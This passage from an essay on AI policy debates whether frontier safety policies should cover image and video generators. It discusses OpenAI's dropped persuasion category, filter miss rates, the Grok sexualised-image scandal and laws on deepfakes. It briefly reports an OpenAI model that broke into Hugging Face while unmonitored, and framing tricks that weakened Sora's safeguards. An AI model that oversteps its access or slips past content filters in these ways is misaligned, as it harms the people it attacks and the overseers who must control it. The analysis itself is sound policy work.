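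This argument is persuasive for older diffusion models, which could barely spell a label. For newer generators, it depends on safeguards carrying over from text to pictures. A model that has learned to refuse to write out a protocol may still produce a poster of it, and a filter built for prose may miss instructions spread over labels and arrows. Experiments are needed to test both possibilities. OpenAI did not assume that text safeguards would carry over when it gave ChatGPT Images 2.0 its own biological safeguards.

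### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Deception is the danger people most readily associate with generated images and video, and OpenAI's framework covered it until April 2025. The 2023 version defined persuasion as the risk of convincing people to change their beliefs or to act through "both static and interactive model-generated content". A video counts as static content, so this definition fit media generators better than Google's current threshold does.

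OpenAI was mainly concerned with cost. Highly persuasive work, such as a personal conversation with a voter or a polished podcast, takes people a lot of effort. A model could produce anything up to its own level of ability for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore graded models by the human work they could match:

| Level | What the model's content can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
|---|---|---|
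| Low | Persuade as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Match typical human work, such as a newspaper op-ed or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Similar to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
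| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if it scored High or lower. The company called its estimates of these levels speculative.

In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI dropped the persuasion category and did not move it to the list for further study. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". In the framework's one paragraph on persuasion, OpenAI writes that many of these risks need solutions at the level of society.

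OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria for a tracked domain persuasion fails, and the answer isn't obvious. The risk is plausible, since OpenAI itself described a path to harm in 2023. It is arguably also new, since the test for novelty considers cost and the old category focused on low-cost persuasion. Whether it can be measured is more doubtful, because a change of opinion among volunteers is weak evidence of an effect on a national election. A stolen election would not count as severe enough unless it led to something like a war or an economic collapse. The dispute came to centre on the remaining criterion, that harm must be immediate or have no feasible remedy.

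OpenAI moved persuasion out of its safety framework and into its other rules. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations after release. It helps steer C2PA, an industry body that sets a standard for provenance metadata, and has supported provenance bills in Florida and California. According to OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, it has since endorsed a European code on the transparency of AI-generated content, which is separate from the code for general-purpose models. These measures all concern how people use or label content. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would no longer assess models before release for their ability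 to persuade or manipulate people.

Several people criticised the decision in the same article. Oren Etzioni, who founded TrueMedia to fight manipulated media, called it a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and two other policy institutes, said persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states.

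Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their lists just as their models came close to posing them. She also objected to the policies' focus on "frontier" models, because companies had used technical definitions of the word to avoid publishing safety evaluations. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Her objection applies equally to image and video generators, which the word also tends to exclude.

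The blogger thezvi made a more theoretical criticism in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The only technical explanation thezvi could find for the removal was the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. The blogger granted that this requirement makes some sense, since harms that people can deal with after they start are less urgent to prepare for, but argued that a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince people not to deal with the harm, or that the AI wasn't persuasive. Damage that could in theory be reversed would then be permanent in practice.

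This argument is good when applied to a chatbot that can answer objections and adapt to each person. It is weaker for a video, which stays the same while fact-checkers debunk it. A video generator could still make new clips in response, but somebody would have to plan that campaign.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who was otherwise critical of OpenAI in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, wrote in a footnote that dropping persuasion "seems right to me". Stein-Perlman was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but less about changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus. This defence leaves some room for concern about media generators, because someone who posts a fake video of an explosion is usually trying to deceive people about what happened rather than change their opinions.

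An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion. The researcher argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is more amorphous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more neutral, saying the persuasive power of AI in politics was "still a contested issue".

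Later events support the point about measurement, but they also show that a company can include a risk in its policy without a mature test for it. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's revision, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to Google's policy, drawing on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google's threshold for this risk is still exploratory, and OpenAI's governance framework has no threshold for it.

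### The harm builds up slowly

If propaganda does its damage over months, journalists, platforms and courts have time to respond, whereas a released pathogen gives them very little. This argument for the exclusion makes three empirical assumptions, that media generators do harm mainly through deception, that the harm accumulates slowly, and that society can notice and repair it. It also depends on a policy choice, that companies should reserve frontier safety policies for harms that leave no time for repair.

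Google states the rationale most clearly, citing the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" and "the viability of social defenses", but it uses these reasons only to justify moderate security for a manipulative model's weights. It recommends the same level of security for its weapons and cyberattack thresholds, so anyone who uses this reasoning to leave out media generators altogether goes much further than Google does.

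The argument doesn't cover a single fake that appears during a military standoff or while stock markets are open, when people may react before anyone can correct it. A correction can also come too late to help, since a fact-check published after an election can't change how people voted.

Defenders can reply that a fast harm must also be severe to count. When a market falls for ten minutes and recovers, there is no lasting loss of hundreds of billions of dollars, although some traders will have lost money to others. Leaders who could start a war also have radar, satellites and telephones, and need not rely on a clip from social media. Both replies are empirical claims, and past false alarms are evidence about them. The defence in these cases depends entirely on these two claims, because a fake that caused thousands of deaths within hours would meet OpenAI's requirement of immediate harm.

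### Filters and usage rules already do the work

Companies already restrict what their media generators produce, so a further assessment may seem redundant. This argument assumes that existing filters and rules prevent the serious harms, and that a frontier assessment would lead to roughly the same safeguards. If both of these empirical claims are true, companies would gain nothing by bringing generators under their frontier safety policies.

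Sora shows that a company can do a lot without relying on such an assessment. OpenAI checked prompts and uploaded images, kept blocklists, and ran classifiers on finished videos. It also customised a GPT model to look for things such as deceptive content. Since videos take a while to generate anyway, this slower, more careful check did not make users wait longer.

A company can also take a hosted model offline. Stein-Perlman argues that small-scale biological or cyber misuse would probably come to light first, and that the company could then withdraw the model. The same reasoning would apply to a hosted media generator, but not to one whose weights are public.

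But filters work on content, so they can miss deception, which often depends on context. OpenAI gave the example of a protest scene, which is legitimate in a film but can become disinformation when someone presents it as a current event. The company concluded that preventing every problem of this kind was neither practical nor advisable. Filters are more likely to work against weapons diagrams, which are dangerous whatever caption a user adds.

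The required strength of a filter also depends on the harm. Sora 2's filters missed 4.5% of the test videos that broke the rules on political persuasion. If each attempt had that chance of getting through, independently of the others, a user who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.955²⁰ ≈ 60%

A filter that lets through one political clip in twenty may be good enough for an entertainment app, but a single picture that the filter misses could be enough for someone who lacks only one step in making a weapon. The one-in-twenty figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI can ban a user who keeps trying. Outside testers of the first Sora found that medical or science-fiction settings weakened its safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added further protections.

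A company needs to know a model's capabilities before it can judge whether its filters are strong enough. Defenders could answer that a company can apply its strongest safeguards without the assessment. That might be sensible, but it would still bring the generator under the policy.

### Attention belongs to the worst risks

Safety teams have limited time, and a policy that covers every harm may protect people less well against the few that could kill thousands. OpenAI says it sets a high bar for severe harm so that "the most severe risks" will "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Even in 2023, when its categories still included persuasion, the company wanted a fairly compact set so that it could "go deep" in each. Its more thorough assessments can include expert red teaming and laboratory studies by outside groups, which are expensive.

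The premise that attention is scarce is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that including media generators would take much attention away from other dangers. In 2026, OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reported, based on chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account, that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The episode gives defenders of the exclusion some support. If OpenAI can overlook a dangerous agent, they might reasonably want its safety staff to spend their time on agents.

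Critics can draw the opposite lesson, since excluding media generators also relies on estimates of what untested models can do. The defenders' reading seems somewhat stronger for systems like the first Sora, because underestimating an agent that can attack other companies' computers would probably do much more harm than underestimating a tool that makes 20-second clips.

Still, a policy can expand to cover more harms or more models. Adding fraud, election lies and sexual imagery to OpenAI's list of severe harms would probably weaken the focus that the list exists to provide. OpenAI could instead apply its existing question about biological weapons to an image generator, which would bring one more model under the policy without adding any harms. This could also save some work, because the company expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next.

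The tests would be harder to reuse because graders, who now mostly judge text, would have to judge pictures. Defenders of the exclusion can object that the same few biosecurity experts would have to design these tests, for a danger that may prove negligible. That objection is reasonable for an app that makes short entertainment clips, but much less convincing for an image generator built on a language model that the company already treats as High in biology.

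## The view that media generators belong in the policies

Few people have argued outright that frontier safety policies should cover image and video generators. Critics of the policies usually ask for related changes, such as tests of fine-tuned models or stronger protection for elections, that would incidentally cover some generators. *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025), from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, is typical. In it, the Center described Google's new Veo 3 as possibly the point at which video generation stopped being a toy, and criticised Anthropic for weakening its safety commitments before releasing Claude Opus 4, a language model that had clearly improved people's performance in trials on acquiring biological weapons. The Center did not ask whether Google had tested Veo 3 for anything comparable.

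The case for inclusion therefore has to be put together from arguments made for other purposes. One is about dangerous knowledge and another is about manipulation, and a reader can accept either without the other.

### Judging a model by what it enables

A policy meant to stop people from building weapons should cover models based on what they enable people to do, whatever form the output takes. A model that has dangerous knowledge and can write legible text inside a picture can pass that knowledge on. If a chatbot refuses to write out a 2,000-word protocol, an unfiltered image generator with the same knowledge could deliver it in ten posters of 200 readable words each.

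This follows fairly directly from how the companies define the danger. Microsoft rates a model High for weapons if it gives "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person's ability to develop and deliver a known threat, according to the policy text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI describes its biological category as including "access to expert knowledge and assistance with laboratory work". Like Google's threshold, these definitions describe what the user gains from the model, and none of them requires the help to be text.

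*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) turns the same idea into a study design for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It defines uplift for a non-expert as a reduction in the time, skill, judgment or tacit knowledge they need, any of which can count. Evaluators choose participants who are not subject experts, set the range of attacks to cover, and check whether participants produce significantly better attack plans with the model than with public tools. They measure help with writing a plan from scratch separately from help with improving an existing one.

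The design is meant for language models, but evaluators could give participants an image generator and keep most of the rest. Improving an existing plan would suit a generator that can edit pictures, since a participant could upload a drawing and ask for a corrected version. People also often pick up tacit knowledge by watching, so a picture might add something that text doesn't.

OpenAI comes closest to this view in practice, having tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 against its biology threshold. Some outside researchers also test text and image models together. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) applied one evaluation protocol to seven models, including two image generators, Seedream 4.5 and Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image). The researchers argued that studies of a single medium or a narrow class of attacks make it hard to judge how safe a model is. This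 supports common testing, but they were writing about safety in general, not the thresholds in company policies.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained in 2025 that OpenAI's revised framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, Goldman and Kahn reported. These are models that a developer has trained further for a particular purpose, and an image generator made by further training a language model would arguably be one. Under OpenAI's rule, a model fine-tuned from one that did not reach High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. This exemption does not cover models fine-tuned from a High model, and OpenAI treated every model in its GPT-5.6 family as High in biology.

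The most serious objection to the argument is that the company has already tested the language model and would learn nothing new by testing its pictures. If so, the language model's result should carry over to the image generator whether it is good or bad. Google has used results below its thresholds to conclude that image models built on Gemini are probably below them too. By the same reasoning, an image generator built on a High language model should count as High until somebody shows otherwise. The company could skip the capability test, but the generator would still belong in the policy and would need safeguards that work on pictures.

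A sceptic could object that the danger is uncertain even for text, so companies shouldn't extend the worry to pictures. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that general-purpose AI can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments. But according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it also found that how much this increases real-world risk is substantially uncertain, because there are practical barriers to making such weapons.

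I don't think this objection works against a demand for consistency.

The argument is only that if laboratory instructions are worth testing for as text, they are worth testing for as pictures. Someone who doubts the danger in both cases has a reason to relax the biology thresholds for every model, not to exempt only image generators.

The argument gives little reason to test a small generator with no language model behind it. Even if such a model can spell, the user has to supply the text of the protocol, so the generator only reproduces what the user already has.

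The whole product matters, though, not only the network that draws the picture. When OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, the language model rewrote users' requests into detailed prompts for the image model. In such a product, the knowledge can come from the language model even if the image model has none. OpenAI's policy can cover such a product because it applies to "deployments" as well as models.

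Judging a model by what it enables also makes some tests unnecessary. Image models can't write and run code, as OpenAI noted for ChatGPT Images 2.0, so advocates of this approach should expect most image generators to need tests only for weapons.

### Manipulation as a severe harm

The argument about manipulation is that deception can itself do severe harm, so policies should track persuasion and count realistic media towards it. This argument would cover more generators, because a realistic fake requires no scientific knowledge. It works only if manipulation can cause severe harm, AI makes it substantially easier, and images or video contribute. Most advocates defend the first two claims and say little about the third.

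The blogger thezvi, for example, argued that the effects of persuasion could be impossible to reverse. Thezvi considered the persuasion category one of the best parts of OpenAI's first framework, and something that other companies' policies lacked. Thezvi thought that society could not be expected to cope with an AI as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", OpenAI's old standard for High, and that companies should track such risks long before they become problems. But the danger thezvi describes comes from letting people talk to the AI, and Oren Etzioni's criticism of OpenAI also concerned language models.

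In Europe, the dispute was about which risks companies must assess by law. The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, from March 2025, made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. Politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to European Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen. They wrote that these risks, such as foreign interference and election manipulation, are systemic and that the most influential AI companies must assess them.

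In a letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), organisations and individuals including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and The Future Society objected that the draft replaced an investigation of risks with "an optional risk selection process by model providers". The same criticism applies to OpenAI's treatment of the first Sora, where the company relied on argument to decide which dangers a video generator could pose. The signatories also rejected the idea that companies that build on a model, rather than the company that trained it, should handle these risks.

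However, the signatories argued that systemic risks need no "further narrowing on severity", which rejects the high severity threshold that frontier safety policies depend on. They did not claim that every harm on their list could kill thousands of people. A company could accept that manipulation sometimes meets the threshold and add it to its policy without changing the policy's purpose. Removing the threshold would turn the policy into a general safety policy, which most companies already have.

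The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of groups that support democracy, came closer to asking for coverage of generated media. In *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025), written after the final Code appeared, EPD welcomed the Code's references to harmful manipulation and democratic processes but found them too vague. It asked for harmful manipulation to explicitly include "AI-enabled disinformation" and for a separate category for elections, civic participation and public trust. Disinformation would naturally include fake images and video, although a company could still read the term as applying mainly to text.

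The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter included harmful manipulation and listed the ability to process images and video as a possible source of risk. But they did not want the duties to apply widely. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the duties. They asked the Commission to confine the duties to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". If free video models can already make a convincing fake, the risk from another such model may not qualify. The drafters therefore support treating manipulation as a systemic risk, but it is unclear whether they would support including media generators in general.

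The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives this view only limited support. It found that AI-generated content can be roughly as effective as human-written content at changing people's beliefs in experiments, but that real-world use of AI for manipulation, though documented, was not yet widespread. The report summarises evidence and doesn't recommend what company policies should cover.

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of severe harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign of fake videos reaches 10 million voters and changes the votes of 0.5% of them. That is 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The campaign would still not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm unless something worse followed, such as a civil conflict. Under the EU Code, undermining the election could be enough. With better measurements of persuasion, we would know whether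 0.5% is realistic, but we would still have to choose which definition to use.

Companies have not settled the question either. Google tracks harmful manipulation, while Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes only for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several leading AI companies, explains in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that the list is short because developers manage a broad range of risks through other policies. Frontier frameworks add scrutiny for the most severe risks of the most advanced models, where conventional risk management may not be adequate.

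On this view, manipulation should stay out of the policies unless ordinary measures can't deal with it, and opponents of inclusion can point to several such measures. OpenAI, for instance, prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. This is a strong objection, because the damage depends on who spreads a video, who sees it and what else they believe, and a laboratory test captures little of that. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required clear labels on deepfakes, and the European Commission (2026) has published a voluntary code on how to mark and label them.

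Advocates can reply that these measures work best against people who are careless or easy to find. Someone who fakes a general's announcement of an attack won't label it, and a company can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer. This reply is convincing for open-weight generators. Monitoring may well be enough against slow campaigns that use hosted generators, so the case for testing them before release depends on whether a single fake can do severe damage before anyone takes it down.

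### Testing while the danger is uncertain

Some people may find both arguments plausible but unproven. The precautionary argument is that companies should test anyway, because a test is cheap compared with a missed threshold. In simple form, an assessment is worth its cost if

C < p × r × H

Here C is the cost of the assessment and H is the loss from a disaster. p is the probability that the generator has crossed a threshold, and r is the probability that, if it has, skipping the assessment leads to a disaster that the assessment would have prevented. Suppose an assessment costs $2 million and a disaster costs $200 billion. The assessment then pays for itself if p × r is above 1 in 100,000, for example if p is more than 1% and r is 1 in 1,000.

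The numbers are invented, and the formula would justify testing even a translation app if the imagined disaster were large enough. Advocates therefore need some way to exclude remote possibilities, and OpenAI's requirement of a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold does this. That requirement would seem to cover an image generator that shares a highly capable language model's knowledge of biology, but not an app that animates holiday photographs.

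The formula also measures cost in money, but the time of a few specialists may be scarcer. Companies could use less of that time by starting with simple, quick tests. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, recommends a tiered approach for general-purpose models, in which capability and safety benchmarks can both trigger closer scrutiny and only some models undergo the more rigorous and costly evaluations. Companies could do the same with media generators, most of which would probably never need the more rigorous tests.

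Companies are already cautious with language models. OpenAI has treated some models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it couldn't rule this out. It was less cautious with the first Sora, ruling out a biological risk by argument without publishing a test result.

The EU Code includes a similar principle. Signatories recognise that when data are too poor for a complete assessment, they should consider how models are developing and how quickly people are adopting them. This is the closest the Code comes to an official precautionary argument, but it applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and many media generators fall outside that class.

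Precaution also matters for dangers that nobody has described yet. In 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* included a process for identifying "unknown unknowns". thezvi criticised the removal of this process and argued that a company can't rely on defending only against threats it can describe in detail. This is a reasonable argument for looking at new kinds of model, but it gives testers little idea of what to look for, so a company could examine a video generator at length and still miss the danger.

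The precautionary argument is strongest for open weights, because a developer can't recall them. The assessment before release is the developer's last chance to hold back a dangerous model. Google acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove the developer's safeguards. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to protect a model's weights only until they publish them.

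Testing also has to be more demanding when a company plans to release a model's weights. OpenAI gives further training as an example of what testers should try in that case, because users will be able to do the same. A video generator that is harmless on release could become more useful to a novice after somebody trains it on expert footage and shares the result.

However, including media generators in existing policies would do little about this, because Tencent, Alibaba and the specialist firms were not on METR's 2025 list. They would have to test before release only if a law required it or they adopted policies of their own.

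## The view that media harms need strict rules of their own

The most serious harms that investigators have so far traced to image and video generators are sexual images of children, sexual images of adults made without their consent, and fraud. Each case is far smaller than the disasters that frontier safety policies exist to prevent. The third main view is that these harms need strict rules, but that a catastrophic-risk policy is the wrong place for them. Such a policy starts from how capable a model is, and a model needs very little capability by current standards to turn a photograph of someone into a fake nude.

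Someone can hold this view and still want companies to test image generators for biological uplift. It conflicts with the case for including image and video generators in frontier policies only where advocates want those policies to cover harms that a narrower law could handle.

### What Grok's image editor did

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. In December 2025 the company gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to a Virginia lawsuit that Rankin (2026) described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Users could ask Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, to undress a stranger in a photo, put her in a bikini or place her in a sexual pose, and Grok would post the result publicly.

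Grok's image output rose about fourteenfold after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Undressing tools already existed, but none was built into a large social network.

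Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual: Conger and colleagues, for The New York Times; the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate; and the research group AI Forensics, in Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed*.

| Estimate | Images examined | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, sorted by two AI models, with manual checks of a selection | 31 December to 8 January | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women (41%) |
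| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images of men, women or children (65%), including 23,000 of children |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

The figures differ mostly because the groups counted different things. The Times counted only women, while CCDH included men and children and treated anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. CCDH also did not check whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, according to *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. The 3 million therefore include some pictures that people made of themselves, as Musk did.

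The figure for children rests on 101 images in CCDH's sample. The Independent put the total number of images at 4.6 million, which gives

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000

Sampling error alone makes any figure from about 19,000 to 28,000 plausible. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, wrote of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That claim is stronger than the method allows, because 23,000 is a central estimate and a picture of a child in swimwear may not meet the legal definition. But all three groups looked only at what Grok posted publicly, and nobody outside the company knows how many images users made in private. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse material and has it taken down, linked Grok's separate app to sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok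 brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

### What xAI's framework covered

The frontier safety policy that xAI (2025) had in force during the scandal is dated 31 December 2025. Like the version that xAI (2025) published in August, it discusses two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Generating images that undress strangers is malicious use in the ordinary sense of the words, and xAI did not limit the policy to catastrophes. It wrote that it was managing "significant risks", including catastrophic ones.

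The measurable limits, however, had little to do with pictures. In August, xAI's test for misuse was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quoted this limit and called xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless". Even read strictly, the limit would not have helped much here, because it is meant for rare attempts and abusive image requests were common. If users had made 3 million such requests and Grok had refused 95% of them, it would still have produced 150,000 images.

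xAI's later documents keep the same focus. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, reports assessments for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for a model that accepts images but returns only text. The policy that xAI (2026) issued in June follows the EU Code of Practice and its four risk domains. It mentions harm to "fundamental rights", which could describe what happened to the women on X, but none of the four domains is about sexual imagery.

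A better capability test probably would not have changed anything. xAI did not need one to learn that an image editor can remove clothes, and other companies had blocked such requests for years. Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to win users. If that is right, the problem was a business decision, which a capability threshold can't detect. This is the best evidence for separate rules, because a ban on the output would have applied regardless of the model's capability.

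### What the company and the regulators did

X restricted the editor to paying users on 8 or 9 January. Virginia's lawyers later wrote that this "simply made that generation profitable". About a week later X blocked requests to its Grok account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but the block did not cover Grok's app or website. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that explicit fakes were still on the platform. The company says it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports people to the police if they try to create such material.

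Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open when last updated on 14 October. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside its duties to protect children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

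The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, but has not reached a decision. Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports that X had filed and found that none of them assessed Grok. One report classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". So the separate rules had the same weakness as the frontier safety policies, since the company chose which of its products to assess. Unlike those policies, the rules let a regulator overrule the company's choice, though the regulator may not act.

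Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies under state consumer protection laws on 23 November 2026. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states say the companies misled the public about safeguards, and that Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself unlawful. The Record (2026), in *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images*, reports that the suits cite CCDH's finding that almost 30% of the images of children were still on X a week or more after being flagged. The states also allege that Grok can still make such images. The courts have not ruled on these claims.

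### Abuse imagery and fraud in figures

Official counts of AI-generated abuse material are rising fast, but some include material that AI did not generate. The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives the reports that American law requires from technology companies, counted 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of that increase came from Amazon, which had found existing abuse images in data it collected for training models. The IWF's count is a better guide to what generators produce because its analysts look at the material itself.

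Surveys suggest that only a small share of cases is reported. UNICEF, working with Interpol and the child protection network ECPAT, estimated in early 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims of sexual deepfakes within a year.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight of the 50, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed an undressing tool next to their portrait or biography. Many of the rest were counted because of traces in search engines, some of which may never have led to an image.

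The best-known case of deepfake fraud is from early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them fake. After the call, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million.

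The FBI first published a figure for AI in its annual internet crime report for 2025. It received about 22,400 complaints involving AI, with losses of about $893 million, out of almost $21 billion for all internet crime. The AI figure includes scams that used only chatbots or cloned voices, so the part due to images and video is smaller. But it leaves out victims who did not report the crime or did not notice that AI was involved. If victims reported 80% of their losses, the American total for crime involving AI would be about $1.1 billion.

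### Why a single-incident test misses them

California's SB 53 counts a financial disaster only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion in damage. In symbols, if the losses in separate cases are L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₙ, the yearly harm is

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

but the law looks only at the largest Lᵢ. The average loss per AI-related complaint to the FBI was about $40,000. At that average, a single incident would have to combine 25,000 complaints to reach $1 billion, more than the FBI received in the whole year. It would take 39 frauds the size of Arup's. OpenAI's own bar, in the hundreds of billions, is at least a hundred times further away.

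A law could fix this for fraud by adding up the losses over a year. That change alone would achieve little in SB 53, which leaves out fraud that a person commits with a fake video. Adding up harms would help even less with sexual imagery. One could reasonably call the release of Grok's editor a single incident that produced 3 million images, but California measures catastrophe in deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so humiliating images would not count, however many there were.

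Whether this is a flaw depends on what the threshold is for. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, hardly any of them in crashes with 50 deaths, and countries deal with them through speed limits and seat belts rather than disaster planning. Fraud is similar because banks and companies can learn from each case before the next one. The Arup fraud would probably have failed if the firm had made employees confirm large transfers by calling a known number. A policy for deciding whether to release a model at all is better kept for harms so severe that there would be no chance to learn from the first case.

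So the division of labour is sensible, provided someone else deals with harm that accumulates. Some laws already do. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission preliminarily found that scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some with AI-made videos of public figures, had been shown billions of times in the EU. It said Meta had failed to assess and reduce a risk made up of millions of small ones, and the fine could reach 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover. However, this duty falls on the platform that shows the advertisements, and the developer of the generator has no similar duty to consider how much fraud its model will enable in total.

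### Laws written for images and video

US law mainly regulates the publication of sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not require developers to stop their generators from producing these images. Britain now has a 48-hour rule too. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

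The EU has gone further with an addition to the AI Act that has banned certain AI systems outright since 2 December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the ban covers companies that sell a system for making non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, companies that sell one without reasonable measures to prevent such use, and people who use one to make the images. Consent must be explicit and freely given, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*.

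The part about reasonable measures matters most for large companies. A general image editor like Grok's has many legitimate uses, so a ban on tools made for undressing people would not cover it, but a duty to build in safeguards does. This part also worries some supporters of the ban. *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the ban as a protection for victims but called for careful drafting so that it would not cover legitimate uses.

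Other rules deal with deception by requiring labels. The AI Act requires visible labels on deepfakes. It also requires generators to mark their output in a form that software can read, and generators on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with this.

China has had a more detailed system since September 2025. Providers must put a visible label on AI-generated content that could mislead the public and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads. They tell viewers that content is AI-generated if they find the hidden label, or that it is suspected of being AI-generated if they find only other signs of AI generation. Users can ask a provider for a file without the visible label, but they must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

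### How well labels survive

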